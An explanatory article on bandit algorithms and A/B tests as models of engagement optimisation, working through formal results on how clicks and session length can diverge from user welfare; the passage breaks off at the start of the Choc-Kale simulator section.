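# Bandit models and A/B tests as simplified models of engagement optimisation

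## Bandits, A/B tests and the engagement metric

A multi-armed bandit is a learning problem in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and receives feedback only on the option it picked. The goal is to maximise the total reward. An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares a measured outcome. Online platforms use both to decide which headlines, videos and home page layouts people see. They usually measure engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, replies, session length or return visits.

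For the user, engagement is a proxy for welfare, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in welfare's place. Welfare is how well off the user is by some stated standard, and mathematical models call it utility. Engagement and welfare often rise and fall together, since people tend to click on things they want to read. Bandits and A/B tests are the simplest formal versions of a process that tries options and keeps whatever raises the measured response, so researchers use them to study what happens when engagement and welfare diverge.

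### Recommendation as a repeated choice

The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with different payout rates and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) applies this idea to a news site that shows each visitor one headline, where the goal is to get as many clicks as possible. Each headline is an "arm", and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. A video service could instead use minutes watched, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each arm has an average reward, which for a headline is its click rate, and this average is unknown at the start.

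The problem is hard because the site can't observe what a visitor would have done with another headline. If it always shows the headline that has performed best so far (exploitation), it can get stuck with one that was only lucky early on. Trying the others (exploration) means showing some visitors headlines that may be worse.

Regret measures how well an algorithm handles the trade-off. It is the reward lost, relative to always choosing the best arm, while the bandit learns. Over T rounds,

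R(T) = μ\* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

where μ\* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) the average reward of the arm that the algorithm picks in round t. If the best headline draws clicks from 12% of visitors and another from 8%, each showing of the weaker one adds 0.04 clicks of regret. The unit is whatever the reward is. An algorithm with low regret in clicks is good at collecting clicks, and the number carries no other information.

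The original application of bandit models was the clinical trial, in which the arms are treatments and the reward is the patient's health. Slivkins lists later uses in which the reward is the number of clicks on articles or whether a user follows a film recommendation. The mathematics is the same, but the reward in these later uses is something the person does, whereas in the trial it was close to the patient's welfare.

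### How the algorithms choose

A purely greedy algorithm always shows the arm with the best estimate so far. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how it can get stuck. Suppose three arms have true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the algorithm starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. If it tries the worst arm first and gets two successes, that arm's estimate jumps, then settles near 0.7, while the estimates for the two better arms stay at 0.5 because the algorithm never tries them.

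Epsilon-greedy fixes this by showing a random arm with some small probability ε in each round, and otherwise showing the arm with the best average. It then updates the average of the arm it showed. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) points out that regret grows linearly if ε is constant, because the algorithm keeps choosing random arms at the same rate forever. If ε shrinks at a suitable rate, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

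Upper-confidence-bound algorithms (UCB) explore where they are uncertain. After trying each arm once, the version that Slivkins presents gives every arm a score,

score = average reward so far + √(2 log T / n),

where n is the number of times the algorithm has shown that arm, and it shows the arm with the highest score. An arm can win because its average is high or because it has had few trials. The bonus halves each time n quadruples, so a poor arm soon drops out of contention.

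Thompson sampling gets a similar effect through random sampling. For each headline, the algorithm keeps an initially flat probability distribution over possible click rates. In each round it draws one click rate at random from each distribution, shows the headline with the highest draw, and updates that headline's distribution according to whether the reader clicked. Russo and colleagues give an example in which two arms have had about a thousand trials each, with success rates near 0.6 and 0.4, and a third has had only a handful, with an estimated rate of 0.4. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy would explore the second arm as often as the third, even though the second is almost certainly worse than the first and the third might still be better.

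UCB's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is the slowest growth any algorithm can achieve. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the logarithm. In this sense a good bandit algorithm's regret "levels off", though it never stops growing.

### Contextual bandits

A plain bandit algorithm is designed to find one best arm for everybody. A contextual bandit receives information about the user or the situation before each choice, and learns which arm suits which context. The historical example is Yahoo's front page, where Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated the articles in an hourly refreshed pool as arms. A click on the highlighted article gave a reward of 1, and anything else gave 0. Their algorithm, LinUCB, predicts each article's click rate as a weighted sum of the user's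 features, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and shows the article with the highest total. In the simpler version, each user was represented by six numbers: degrees of membership in five groups of readers with similar tastes, and a constant.

The team tested LinUCB offline by replaying a log from May 2009, when Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a random slice of visits. They kept the events where LinUCB would have picked the article Yahoo had shown and discarded the rest. Because the logged choices were random, the remaining events give an unbiased estimate of live performance, provided that visits are independent of one another and come from an unchanging distribution. On a week of about 36 million events, LinUCB drew 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy algorithm that ignored user information.

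Li and colleagues introduce the problem as maximising long-term user satisfaction, then formally define it as maximising clicks. This substitution is a reasonable engineering step, but their experiment does not test it. They leave changes in users' interests to future work.

Newer systems follow much the same pattern. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Spotify deployed in March 2025. Its arms are mixes of music and podcasts for the home page, and it explores 1.5% of the time. The reward is 1 if the user engages with any of the recommended shelves, for instance by streaming from one. The paper acknowledges that this reward captures short-term engagement and names long-term satisfaction as a later goal. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American retailer Target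 used LinUCB to choose and order seven of 18 product carousels, with a reward of 1 for a click. Estimated daily regret rose at first and flattened after three days. The estimate comes from a fitted model because nobody can observe the clicks that other layouts would have drawn.

A reward can also combine several measures. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) reports a reward from the fantasy-sports company Dream11 that gives revenue a weight of 1.0 and short-term engagement and long-term retention weights of 0.5 each. These weights make the company's trade-offs explicit, though the reward doesn't include user welfare itself.

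### The A/B test

An A/B test answers the narrower question of whether version B beats version A on a chosen measure. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) describe the procedure in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments. The platform assigns each user at random to the existing version (control) or the changed one (treatment) and shows them the same version on later visits. It logs what people do, computes the same metrics for both groups and compares them at the end. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

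Without random assignment, it is easy to mistake a correlation for a causal effect. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages are less likely to cancel their subscriptions, because heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less.

The overall evaluation criterion is the metric or combination of metrics used to decide which version wins. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say it should be measurable within a short period, such as one to two weeks, and should also drive the organisation's long-term goals. A short test can measure the criterion, but other evidence is needed to show that it drives those goals. Microsoft's search engine Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, such as sessions per user, because revenue alone would favour filling the site with advertisements. A ranking fault at Bing once raised searches and revenue while making the results worse. Kohavi,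 Tang and Xu also say that companies may have to replace click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click, because it is too easy to game.

A/B tests are usually short. *DIRECTOR* (2026) describes one on the Chinese video app Kuaishou that compared two groups, each with 10% of the traffic, for seven days. Any effect on users that takes months to build up would be mostly invisible in such a test.

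An A/B test differs from a bandit mainly in how it allocates traffic. It holds the split fixed and ends in one decision, whereas a bandit keeps moving traffic towards the variant that is performing best. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares the two approaches on Yahoo headlines. Yahoo's existing practice was to give every variant of a headline an equal share of readers for the first hour and then show the winner to everyone. About 24% of all showings fell in that hour, so the losing variants lost many clicks. In simulations, Thompson sampling with an update every five minutes for 48 hours drew 13.54% more clicks than Yahoo's practice in the first hour and 3.69% more overall. The simulated clicks were based on recorded click rates, which were held constant over an article's life. Real click rates after the first hour differed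 from the earlier ones by 12% on average, so Mao and colleagues expect the bandit's advantage to be larger in practice.

A new bandit has little data and must explore, which can lower results at first. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes using data from old A/B tests to predict whether switching to a bandit will be worthwhile.

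In practice, companies use A/B tests to evaluate bandits, as Spotify and Target each did. In Target's test, which ran for almost two weeks, the bandit produced a 4.9% higher click-through rate on the web and smaller gains in orders. Combining the methods protects against a badly chosen reward only if the A/B test uses a different metric from the one the bandit maximises. Target's primary criterion was click-through rate, the same metric the bandit was maximising. The order figures are a partial check on whether clicks led to purchases. Rath and colleagues also took a steady bounce rate (roughly, the share of visitors who leave straight away) as confirmation that the model did not harm user experience, but bounce rate, like clicks and orders, measures only behaviour.

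### Why researchers use them as stand-ins

One reason is that platforms rely on these methods. Kohavi, Tang and Xu list Amazon, Facebook, Google, Netflix and others as companies that run thousands to tens of thousands of controlled experiments a year. Parts of the cycle are now automatic. *AutoLR* (2026) describes AI agents that propose changes to a recommender and a rule that balances exploration and exploitation in allocating trials among the proposals. People still control live A/B tests and full rollout. The paper also documents a failure that can occur in any process that keeps the winning proposal, in which a proposal wins because of noise, becomes the new baseline, and produces apparent progress that nobody can reproduce.

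A bandit's objective is also explicit, because one line defines the reward. From that line and a few assumptions, a theorist can prove what the algorithm will end up showing and how quickly it will get there. A large recommender may combine dozens of predictions, and an outsider can struggle to say what the whole system maximises. In an A/B test, random assignment lets an experimenter separate cause from correlation, so a fall in satisfaction among users who got a change is evidence about the change, not about the kind of people who got it.

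Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* that bandits are common in theoretical work, but most recommenders use supervised-learning heuristics trained on past behaviour to predict a purchase, a click or watch time. A result about bandits applies to such a system only to the extent that the system also ends up showing whatever earned the most engagement.

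### What the basic model assumes

The basic bandit model relies mainly on five assumptions. An A/B test does not need all of them to estimate a difference between two groups, but concluding that the winning version is better for users in the long run requires similar assumptions.

- *Fixed preferences.* An arm's average reward stays the same however often the user has met it. Leqi and colleagues tested this with people rating comics and found that it does not hold.
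- *One-step reward.* A choice affects the reward in the current round and nothing later. A system that optimises the immediate reward and ignores how its choice affects later ones is a myopic learner.
- *Independent users.* One person's response does not depend on what other people saw. The matching condition for an A/B test is the absence of interference, which is an effect of one user's test version on the outcomes of users in another group.
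- *A fixed set of items.* The options do not change in response to the algorithm. LinUCB can handle articles that come and go, but it has no representation of a writer who changes style because of what gets shown.
- *Reward equals value.* More reward means a better-off user. The proofs about regret do not need this. It comes in when someone reads a proof about clicks as good news for the people clicking.

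Contextual bandits relax some of these assumptions. If the context includes how bored a user is, the algorithm can respond to boredom, but it still doesn't account for how its choices affect the next context.

The alternative is a model with user state, meaning anything about the user that past recommendations can change, such as satisfaction, boredom, habit or interests. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example about boredom. Let x be a viewer's attention span and q the quality of the recommended video. Watch time is q × x. After each video, the attention span becomes 0.5x + q, so it halves and then rises by the quality of the video.

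With quality held at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality is then cut to 0.5, watch time drops immediately to 1, then to 0.75 and 0.625, and eventually settles at 0.5. The immediate loss is half, and the eventual loss is three quarters. A bandit that compares one-round rewards would still prefer the better video here, so ignoring the state distorts the size of the effect but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can also change if a video gains attention now but reduces it later. Dean and colleagues argue that standard recommender designs fail to account for such feedback because they tend to treat viewers' preferences as fixed, and that most simulators also treat the available content as fixed.

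### Two headlines

A proxy can fail without any of these dynamics. Suppose a site has two headlines for the same story, one accurate and one misleading, and readers who click on the misleading one feel cheated. Preferences are fixed, readers are independent, the headlines never change, and one showing doesn't affect the next. The only assumption that fails is that reward equals value. The welfare numbers below are made up, with a worthwhile read set at +1.

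| Headline | Click rate | Value per click to the reader | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Welfare per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 12% | −0.5 | 120 | −60 |
| Sound | 8% | +1 | 80 | +80 |

Start with an A/B test that uses clicks as its criterion. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives the number of users for each group:

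n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.04² ≈ 880.

So a test with about 880 users per group would usually detect the difference in clicks and pick the wrong headline. A bigger test would do so more reliably. The experimental method is not at fault. If the site could observe each reader's welfare exactly, the same formula gives a sample size of only about 40 users per group (a rough figure at so small a size), and the sound headline would win.

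A bandit does the same thing gradually. Let S be the number of times it shows the sound headline in T showings. Its regret in clicks is R = 0.04 × S. The welfare loss, compared with always showing the sound headline, is 0.14 for every showing of the misleading one, or 0.14 × (T − S). Put together,

welfare loss = 0.14 × T − 3.5 × R.

With a good algorithm, the regret R levels off, so the welfare loss grows by almost 0.14 with each further showing. If the bandit shows the sound headline 5,000 times in a million, its regret is only 200 clicks, but the welfare loss is 139,300. By the same formula, an algorithm that learns less well does readers less harm. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε of 10% keeps showing the sound headline 5% of the time, and welfare per 1,000 showings is −53 instead of −60.

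Mao and colleagues report that their bandit cut showings of "sub-optimal" headlines by 71.53%, which they count as a benefit to user experience. They use "sub-optimal" to mean having a lower click rate. That may well be a fair description for most pairs of headlines, but with this pair the bandit would show the sound headline less often.

Clicks can rank the headlines wrongly even if the misleading one does no harm. If each click on it were worth +0.5, it would yield 60 units per 1,000 showings, compared with 80 for the sound headline. The sound headline is better for readers whenever a click on the misleading one is worth less than two thirds as much as a click on the sound one. Two thirds is the sound headline's click rate divided by the misleading one's. Clicks rank the headlines correctly if clicks on both are worth about the same positive amount.

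To address clickbait, Mao and colleagues suggest giving less weight to clicks when the reader soon leaves the article. In this example, the bandit would switch to the sound headline if the average click on the misleading one then counted for less than two thirds of a click on the sound one. If the misleading story holds its readers almost as long as the sound one, the bandit will keep showing it.

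## Mathematical models in which more engagement can mean less benefit

The example of the two headlines shows that clicks can rank options wrongly, but its numbers were made up to produce a gap between clicks and value. Theorists have tried to explain such gaps by modelling how people decide what to consume and when to stop. They have found that a gap can arise because users struggle to stop, or because a platform never offers some users the things they would value most.

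### Users who stay longer than they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party with a bowl of crisps. A guest who empties the bowl may love crisps, or may hope the host will move it. A host who goes only by what guests eat will refill the bowl either way, because that host assumes that people's choices show what they want. This assumption is called revealed preference.

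In the model, two decision-makers share control of each user. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. "System 2" is reflective and looks ahead. The user's utility is system 2's utility, so the pleasures of system 1 count for nothing in themselves. The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and four numbers describe the situation:

- *p*, the pull of the next item, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user carries on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
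- *q*, the span of real interest, is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more. With probability 1 − q it has had enough, and further items in that session are worth nothing to it.
- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.

A session has two parts. The first lasts until system 2 would choose to stop. This happens with probability 1 − q after each item, so the first part contains 1/(1 − q) items on average, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. System 1 has no effect during this part because system 2 would continue anyway. Each item brings a net gain of v − W.

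The second part contains whatever the user consumes after that point. There is one extra item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) items on average. Each one costs the user W, because the user gives up the alternative and gets nothing in return. Adding the two parts gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

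System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking system 1's behaviour into account. If the expected utility of opening it is negative, the user stays away, and engagement and utility are both zero.

The table uses W = 1 and v = 2 throughout.

| Pull (p) | Span (q) | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (no visit) | 0 |
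| 0.5 | 0.875 | 9 | 7 |

In the first four rows, system 2 wants five items and would gain 5 from them. When p is 0.5, the user also sees one unwanted item on average, which reduces utility to 4. Raising p to 0.8 increases the average number of unwanted items to four, so the session grows from six items to nine while utility falls from 4 to 1. At p = 5/6, an average of five unwanted items cancels out the benefit of the five wanted ones, and at any higher p the user quits.

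The platform in this model sells no advertisements and aims only to make users better off. It goes wrong because it treats longer sessions as a sign of greater benefit.

### What session data cannot show

The last row of the table also has nine items per session, but this time because the content holds system 2's interest for longer. The user gets eight wanted items and one unwanted one, and utility rises from 4 to 7. An A/B test that compared average session length would give this change the same score as the increase in pull.

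Looking at the whole distribution of session lengths instead of the average would help a platform in some cases. But the platform still couldn't tell which number is the pull and which is the span, because swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution. For example, if W = 1 and v = 5, content with p = 0.5 and q = 0.875 gives a utility of 31 per session, while content with p = 0.875 and q = 0.5 gives a utility of 1. Both have the same distribution of session lengths, with an average of nine items.

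Suppose that a bandit algorithm chooses among feeds with p at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, with q = 0.8 and v = 2 as before, and the reward is session length. The average rewards are 6, 9 and 0, so the algorithm settles on p = 0.8. With more closely spaced options, it would move towards p = 5/6, where visiting leaves the user no better off than staying away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the platform can vary only pull, the content that maximises engagement gives the user zero utility.

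As p rises, engagement grows steadily until the user suddenly goes "cold turkey" and leaves. In a mixed population, users would leave at different points, since those with better alternatives leave sooner. With v = 2 and q = 0.8, a user whose alternative is worth 1.5 leaves once p passes 0.625. Average session length among the remaining users can keep rising while the audience shrinks, which is one reason to measure return visits as well.

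### When engagement and utility rise together

If the pull is zero and a platform improves its content so that both v and q go up, sessions get longer and users benefit, so revealed preference works well. Some pull can also be good for users if items with more pull tend to be more valuable. Suppose that v = 2 + p, with q = 0.8 and W = 1 as before. As p rises from zero, utility climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at p ≈ 0.55, then falls to zero at p ≈ 0.9, where users quit. Session length rises throughout, from 5 items at p = 0 to 6.2 when utility peaks and 14.5 when users quit. A platform that stopped raising p early enough would leave its users better off than with no pull, but it couldn't tell from session lengths alone where to stop.

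Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises utility, the engagement-maximising content has either more pull, or a longer span and a lower value per item. The second possibility involves no lapse of self-control. For example, a platform might be able to offer a tutorial in a short version (v = 3, q = 0.5) or a padded one (v = 1.5, q = 0.8), both with no pull. The short version takes two items on average and yields a utility of 4, whereas the padded one takes five and yields 2.5. Viewers of the padded version are right to keep watching because they haven't reached the answer yet.

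Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content has much pull and all items have roughly equal value. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, every item's value is within 0.05 of 2, and the best content for users gives five-item sessions. The loss is then at most about 0.6, out of a utility of about 5. The researchers compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill.

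Design features also change these numbers. Autoplay raises the pull because it gives system 2 fewer chances to stop the viewing. A reminder to take a break lowers both the pull and the average value of the feed, so it helps users a lot where pull is high and does little where pull is low. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using these effects to learn about content. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip probably has more pull. This inference depends on a correct assumption about what autoplay does, which viewing data can't establish.

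Showing more videos on a suggestion screen gives system 2 a better choice, but each thumbnail is another chance to catch system 1. If each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of catching it, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. In the examples that Kleinberg and colleagues compute, the number of videos that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user. They also construct a case where the engagement-maximising number is lower, because a user with more options becomes pickier and leaves sooner.

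### Users who choose well from a narrow menu

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) assumes that users have no self-control problem. On each visit, the platform shows two items, and the user either picks one or leaves, whichever they value most. The platform records whether the user chose an item, counting any choice as 1 however much the user valued it.

Items are either popular or niche. A popular item has the same basic value for every user (1 in the numerical example). A niche item is worth (1 − s)/s to a small share *s* of users, the enthusiasts, and −1 to everyone else. Its average value across all users is therefore zero, the same as the value of leaving. The value of each option varies at random from visit to visit, so people sometimes leave even when the menu suits them.

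With the random variation that Besbes and colleagues assume, engagement and utility follow standard formulas. If the two items have basic values a and b, then

probability of choosing an item = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ),

expected utility = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ).

Two popular items give a probability of 0.845 and a utility of 1.86. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, an ordinary user's probability falls to 0.755, while an enthusiast's rises to almost 1.

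Suppose that one user in a thousand is an enthusiast. Finding that person gains the platform about 0.155 choices per visit, while testing anybody else loses it 0.089 choices on the first visit. As enthusiasts become rarer, the expected gain from a test shrinks towards zero, but the loss does not. Besbes and colleagues prove that below some share of enthusiasts, the policy that maximises engagement always shows everybody two popular items. This lack of exploration is optimal for the stated reward, unlike when a greedy algorithm gets stuck, so a better algorithm for maximising engagement would not change it.

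The result for utility is different because utility has no upper limit, while engagement is capped at one choice per visit. If one user in a thousand is an enthusiast for a niche item, the item is worth 999 to that user. Averaged over all users, that is about 1 per visit, a substantial amount next to the 1.86 from popular items.

Besbes and colleagues propose a policy they call PEAR (Posterior-based Exploration-driven Adaptive Recommendations). It works as follows:

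1. Show a new user one popular item and one niche item.
2. After each visit, use the user's choice to update the probability that this user is an enthusiast.
3. Keep showing the mixed pair as long as that probability is at least as high as it was at the start. If it drops below, switch to two popular items.

When enthusiasts are rare and very keen, they almost always take the niche item, so a single refusal ends the test. Ordinary users take it by chance about 9% of the time, so their test lasts 1.1 visits on average. PEAR never measures how much users enjoy items, but it must be given the share of enthusiasts and the value of popular items in advance.

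The table compares PEAR with always showing popular items, in the limit where enthusiasts are very rare. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives to the next visit relative to the current one.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

At a discount factor of 0, only the current visit matters, so the platform counts the full loss from the test. At 0.99, it looks ahead about a hundred visits, so the loss from a test that usually ends after one visit is nearly negligible. The popular item beside the niche one also reduces the loss, since it gives most people a reason to stay. A patient platform therefore gives up a large gain in utility for a tiny gain in engagement.

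The conflict depends on enthusiasts being very rare. By the model's formulas, with a discount factor of 0.99, PEAR also produces more engagement once enthusiasts make up more than about 0.6% of users. If they made up 5%, it would raise engagement by about 0.8%, and a platform interested only in engagement would want to explore. In simulations where the platform doesn't know the values in advance and niche values follow a continuous distribution, Besbes and colleagues also find that one policy produces more engagement and another more utility when few users like niche items.

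An experiment at Netflix offers a partial check. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix at the time, analysed a 60-day test on about 8.6 million subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other got every improvement Netflix made during the test. The improvements shifted recommendations and viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, but barely affected the most niche titles. Total viewing rose.

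Aridor and colleagues explain this by a shortage of data. A recommender shows hits when it has too little data to predict who would like a less popular title, and better algorithms need less data to make that prediction. So for moderately popular titles, better matching and higher engagement went together, as they do in the Besbes model when enthusiasts are common enough. The small effect on niche titles is equally consistent with that model and with a shortage of data. The experiment measured only viewing, so it can't show how much anyone valued a title.

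### Different causes, different remedies

Both models keep most of the assumptions of the basic bandit: tastes stay fixed, users don't affect one another and no creator responds to the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues let interest run out during a session but otherwise treat users as static, and Besbes and colleagues leave out satiation. The assumption that reward equals value fails in both models, but for different reasons.

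In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user consumes some items that aren't worth consuming, and these still count as engagement. The remedy is to give system 2 more chances to step in, or to choose less tempting content. In Besbes and colleagues' model, the user always chooses correctly from the items offered, so the remedy is to offer a better selection. A break reminder would not help an enthusiast who has never seen a niche item.

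Applying the wrong remedy could make things worse. A user who always picks the best option can't lose from having one more, because they can ignore it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models users who choose by a weighted combination of enrichment (long-term benefit) and temptation. In this model, one extra recommendation can do unlimited harm if it is tempting enough that users choose it and bad enough for them. So exploration helps users who choose well, but for others it may only find what tempts them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives this worry some support. It reports that promoting celebrity videos that urged people to go to sleep raised late-night use of a short-video platform by 14.75%, apparently because it uncovered an unmet demand for celebrity content.

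### Users who steer the algorithm

The users in these models respond to what they see without considering how their response will affect what the platform shows them later. Real users sometimes do, for instance when they skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want more like it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how much foresight this takes.

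Users in Shirali's model also have two systems, but here system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and system 1 determines how long the engagement lasts. Of the two kinds of item, *a* is tempting and holds people for longer, while *b* is more rewarding for the users in question. The algorithm maximises engagement time and infers a user's type from what they accept and refuse. Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. If the user always accepts the singer's songs, the platform has no reason to play anything else.

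Refusing means giving up some reward now in return for better recommendations later. Let r(a) and r(b) be the rewards from the two items, and let γ be the weight that the user gives to the next step relative to the current one. In the simplest case, one refusal is enough to change what the algorithm recommends:

- accepting *a* every time is worth r(a)/(1 − γ);
- refusing *a* once and getting *b* from then on is worth γ × r(b)/(1 − γ).

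Refusal pays if γ is greater than r(a)/r(b). Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must exceed

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

If *b* is worth 1 and *a* is worth 0.5, the user needs to look more than two steps ahead. This rises to more than five steps if *a* is worth 0.8, and more than 20 if it is worth 0.95. Steering therefore takes the most patience when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, though the user also loses the least per step by accepting it. Users with shorter horizons accept the tempting item every time and keep getting it, so their total loss grows for as long as they use the service.

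The threshold applies when other users' habits make the tempting item the algorithm's default. If enough users share the preference for *b*, they can steer the algorithm without meeting the threshold.

A small button that signals disinterest can shorten the horizon, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. It lets a user reveal their type without refusing the tempting item every time. With a button that costs *c* to press, the horizon becomes

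(r(b) − k × r(a) + c) / (r(b) − r(a)),

where *k* is the time that *b* holds the user divided by the time that *a* does. Take rewards of 1 and 0.8 again, a cost of 0.05, and a tempting item that holds people twice as long, so that k = 0.5. The horizon drops from 5 steps to 3.25. If the tempting item holds people ten times as long, it drops only to 4.85, because the user must still refuse that item nine times in ten to discourage the algorithm from showing it. The button therefore helps least against the most tempting content.

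In Shirali's model, an algorithm that maximises only engagement can still end up serving people with inconsistent preferences well, provided they are patient enough to train it. But this leaves the training to users, and it is likely to be harder in practice than in the model, where users know exactly how rewarding each item is and the algorithm starts with an accurate description of how each type of user behaves.

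### Are the conclusions built into the assumptions?

A sceptic could object that these models assume their conclusions. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people consume things they don't want, so consumption necessarily overstates the benefit. Besbes and colleagues assume that a few users receive an enormous benefit that a count of choices can't measure.

Economists have met this objection before. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin lie on a grid and any coin with too few neighbours of its own kind moves to a square where it has enough. The coins usually end up sharply segregated, even if the rule requires only a third of the neighbours to match. Sugden accepts that the supposed cause is built into the model. The model can prove that mild preferences could produce sharp segregation, but concluding that they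 do so in real cities takes an inductive step. Sugden argues that this step is safer the more credible the model is as an account of how the world could be.

Schelling claimed only that simple models can discredit propositions that start with "It stands to reason that". The models of engagement discredit several such propositions, including that people who stay longer are getting more out of a service, that a well-meaning platform with enough session data would learn what is good for its users, and that people who choose sensibly have nothing to fear from a system that maximises their choices. One consistent counterexample to each is enough to show that it is not true in general. A company relies on something close to the first whenever it treats longer sessions as evidence of a better product.

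*Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016) argues that defenders of very simple models haven't explained which features of the models would let us learn about the world, and that they overstate how much we can learn. This is a serious problem for anyone who draws conclusions about a particular platform from these models. It matters much less for the counterexamples, because a single possible case is enough to refute a general rule of inference if we have reason to take that case seriously.

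Kleinberg and colleagues assume that each unwanted item harms the user. If those items were instead worth 0.5 each to the user, utility at p = 0.8 would be 3, not 1, and the user would quit at p = 10/11 instead of 5/6. More pull would still make the user worse off, as long as an unwanted item is worth less than the alternative use of the time. If it is worth more, the conflict disappears. Two other results were proved rather than assumed, namely that pull and span leave identical traces in the data and that engagement peaks exactly where the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which interest fades gradually instead of ending at a random moment, and users behave in much the same way.

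The 53.4% gain in the model of Besbes and colleagues is more fragile. It depends on the assumption that niche items have an average value of zero however few people like them, so the fewer enthusiasts there are, the more each must value the item. If 1% of users were enthusiasts and a niche item were worth 5 to them instead of 99, PEAR would raise average utility by less than 2%. The gain also depends on the value of popular items. If that were 3 instead of 1, the gain for a very patient platform would be about 27%, half the figure in the table. The finding that exploring does little harm is more robust, because it depends on how ordinary users react to a niche item and not on how much enthusiasts love it.

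None of these models can be used to estimate how often engagement and utility diverge, because the theorems hold for whatever values of pull, span and enthusiasm someone puts in, and with some values engagement is an excellent guide to utility. An estimate would need data on the changes that platforms actually test, and on how often the version with longer sessions wins because of stronger pull or padding rather than because people value it more. Models built for this kind of measurement are scarce. Dean and colleagues reviewed models of how recommenders and users shape each other, and found that most of this work tries to anticipate or control the effects of recommenders, with room for much more on monitoring those effects in real systems.

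## Simulated users whose satisfaction changes over time

The models described so far assume that recommendations don't change the user. A simulator can drop that assumption by adding a user state to the bandit's loop. One rule sets how the state affects the reward, and another sets how each recommended item changes the state. A researcher can then run different recommenders on identical simulated users for any number of steps.

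### The Choc-Kale model

The best-known example comes from Google's *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019), which describes a recommender with two kinds of item. "Choc" items get more immediate engagement than "Kale" items, but Choc lowers the user's satisfaction with the service while Kale raises it. Satisfaction changes slowly in the model, partly because field data suggested that people's readiness to click on ads changes over months.

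Each recommendation has three steps:

1. The user engages with the item. On average, engagement is satisfaction (*s*, between 0 and 1) times the item's appeal, which is higher for Choc.
2. The model updates the user's net exposure, *p*. It multiplies the old value by β, a number just below 1, then adds 1 for a Kale item or subtracts 1 for a Choc item.
3. Satisfaction becomes s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp)).

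β sets how long the user remembers past items, and τ sets how strongly that memory affects satisfaction. Satisfaction is 0.5 when p is 0, and it approaches 1 after a long run of Kale and 0 after a long run of Choc, but p always stays within ±1/(1 − β).

In this example, Choc has an appeal of 5 and Kale an appeal of 4, with β = 0.99, τ = 0.03 and p starting at 0. The table compares a recommender that always shows Choc with one that always shows Kale.

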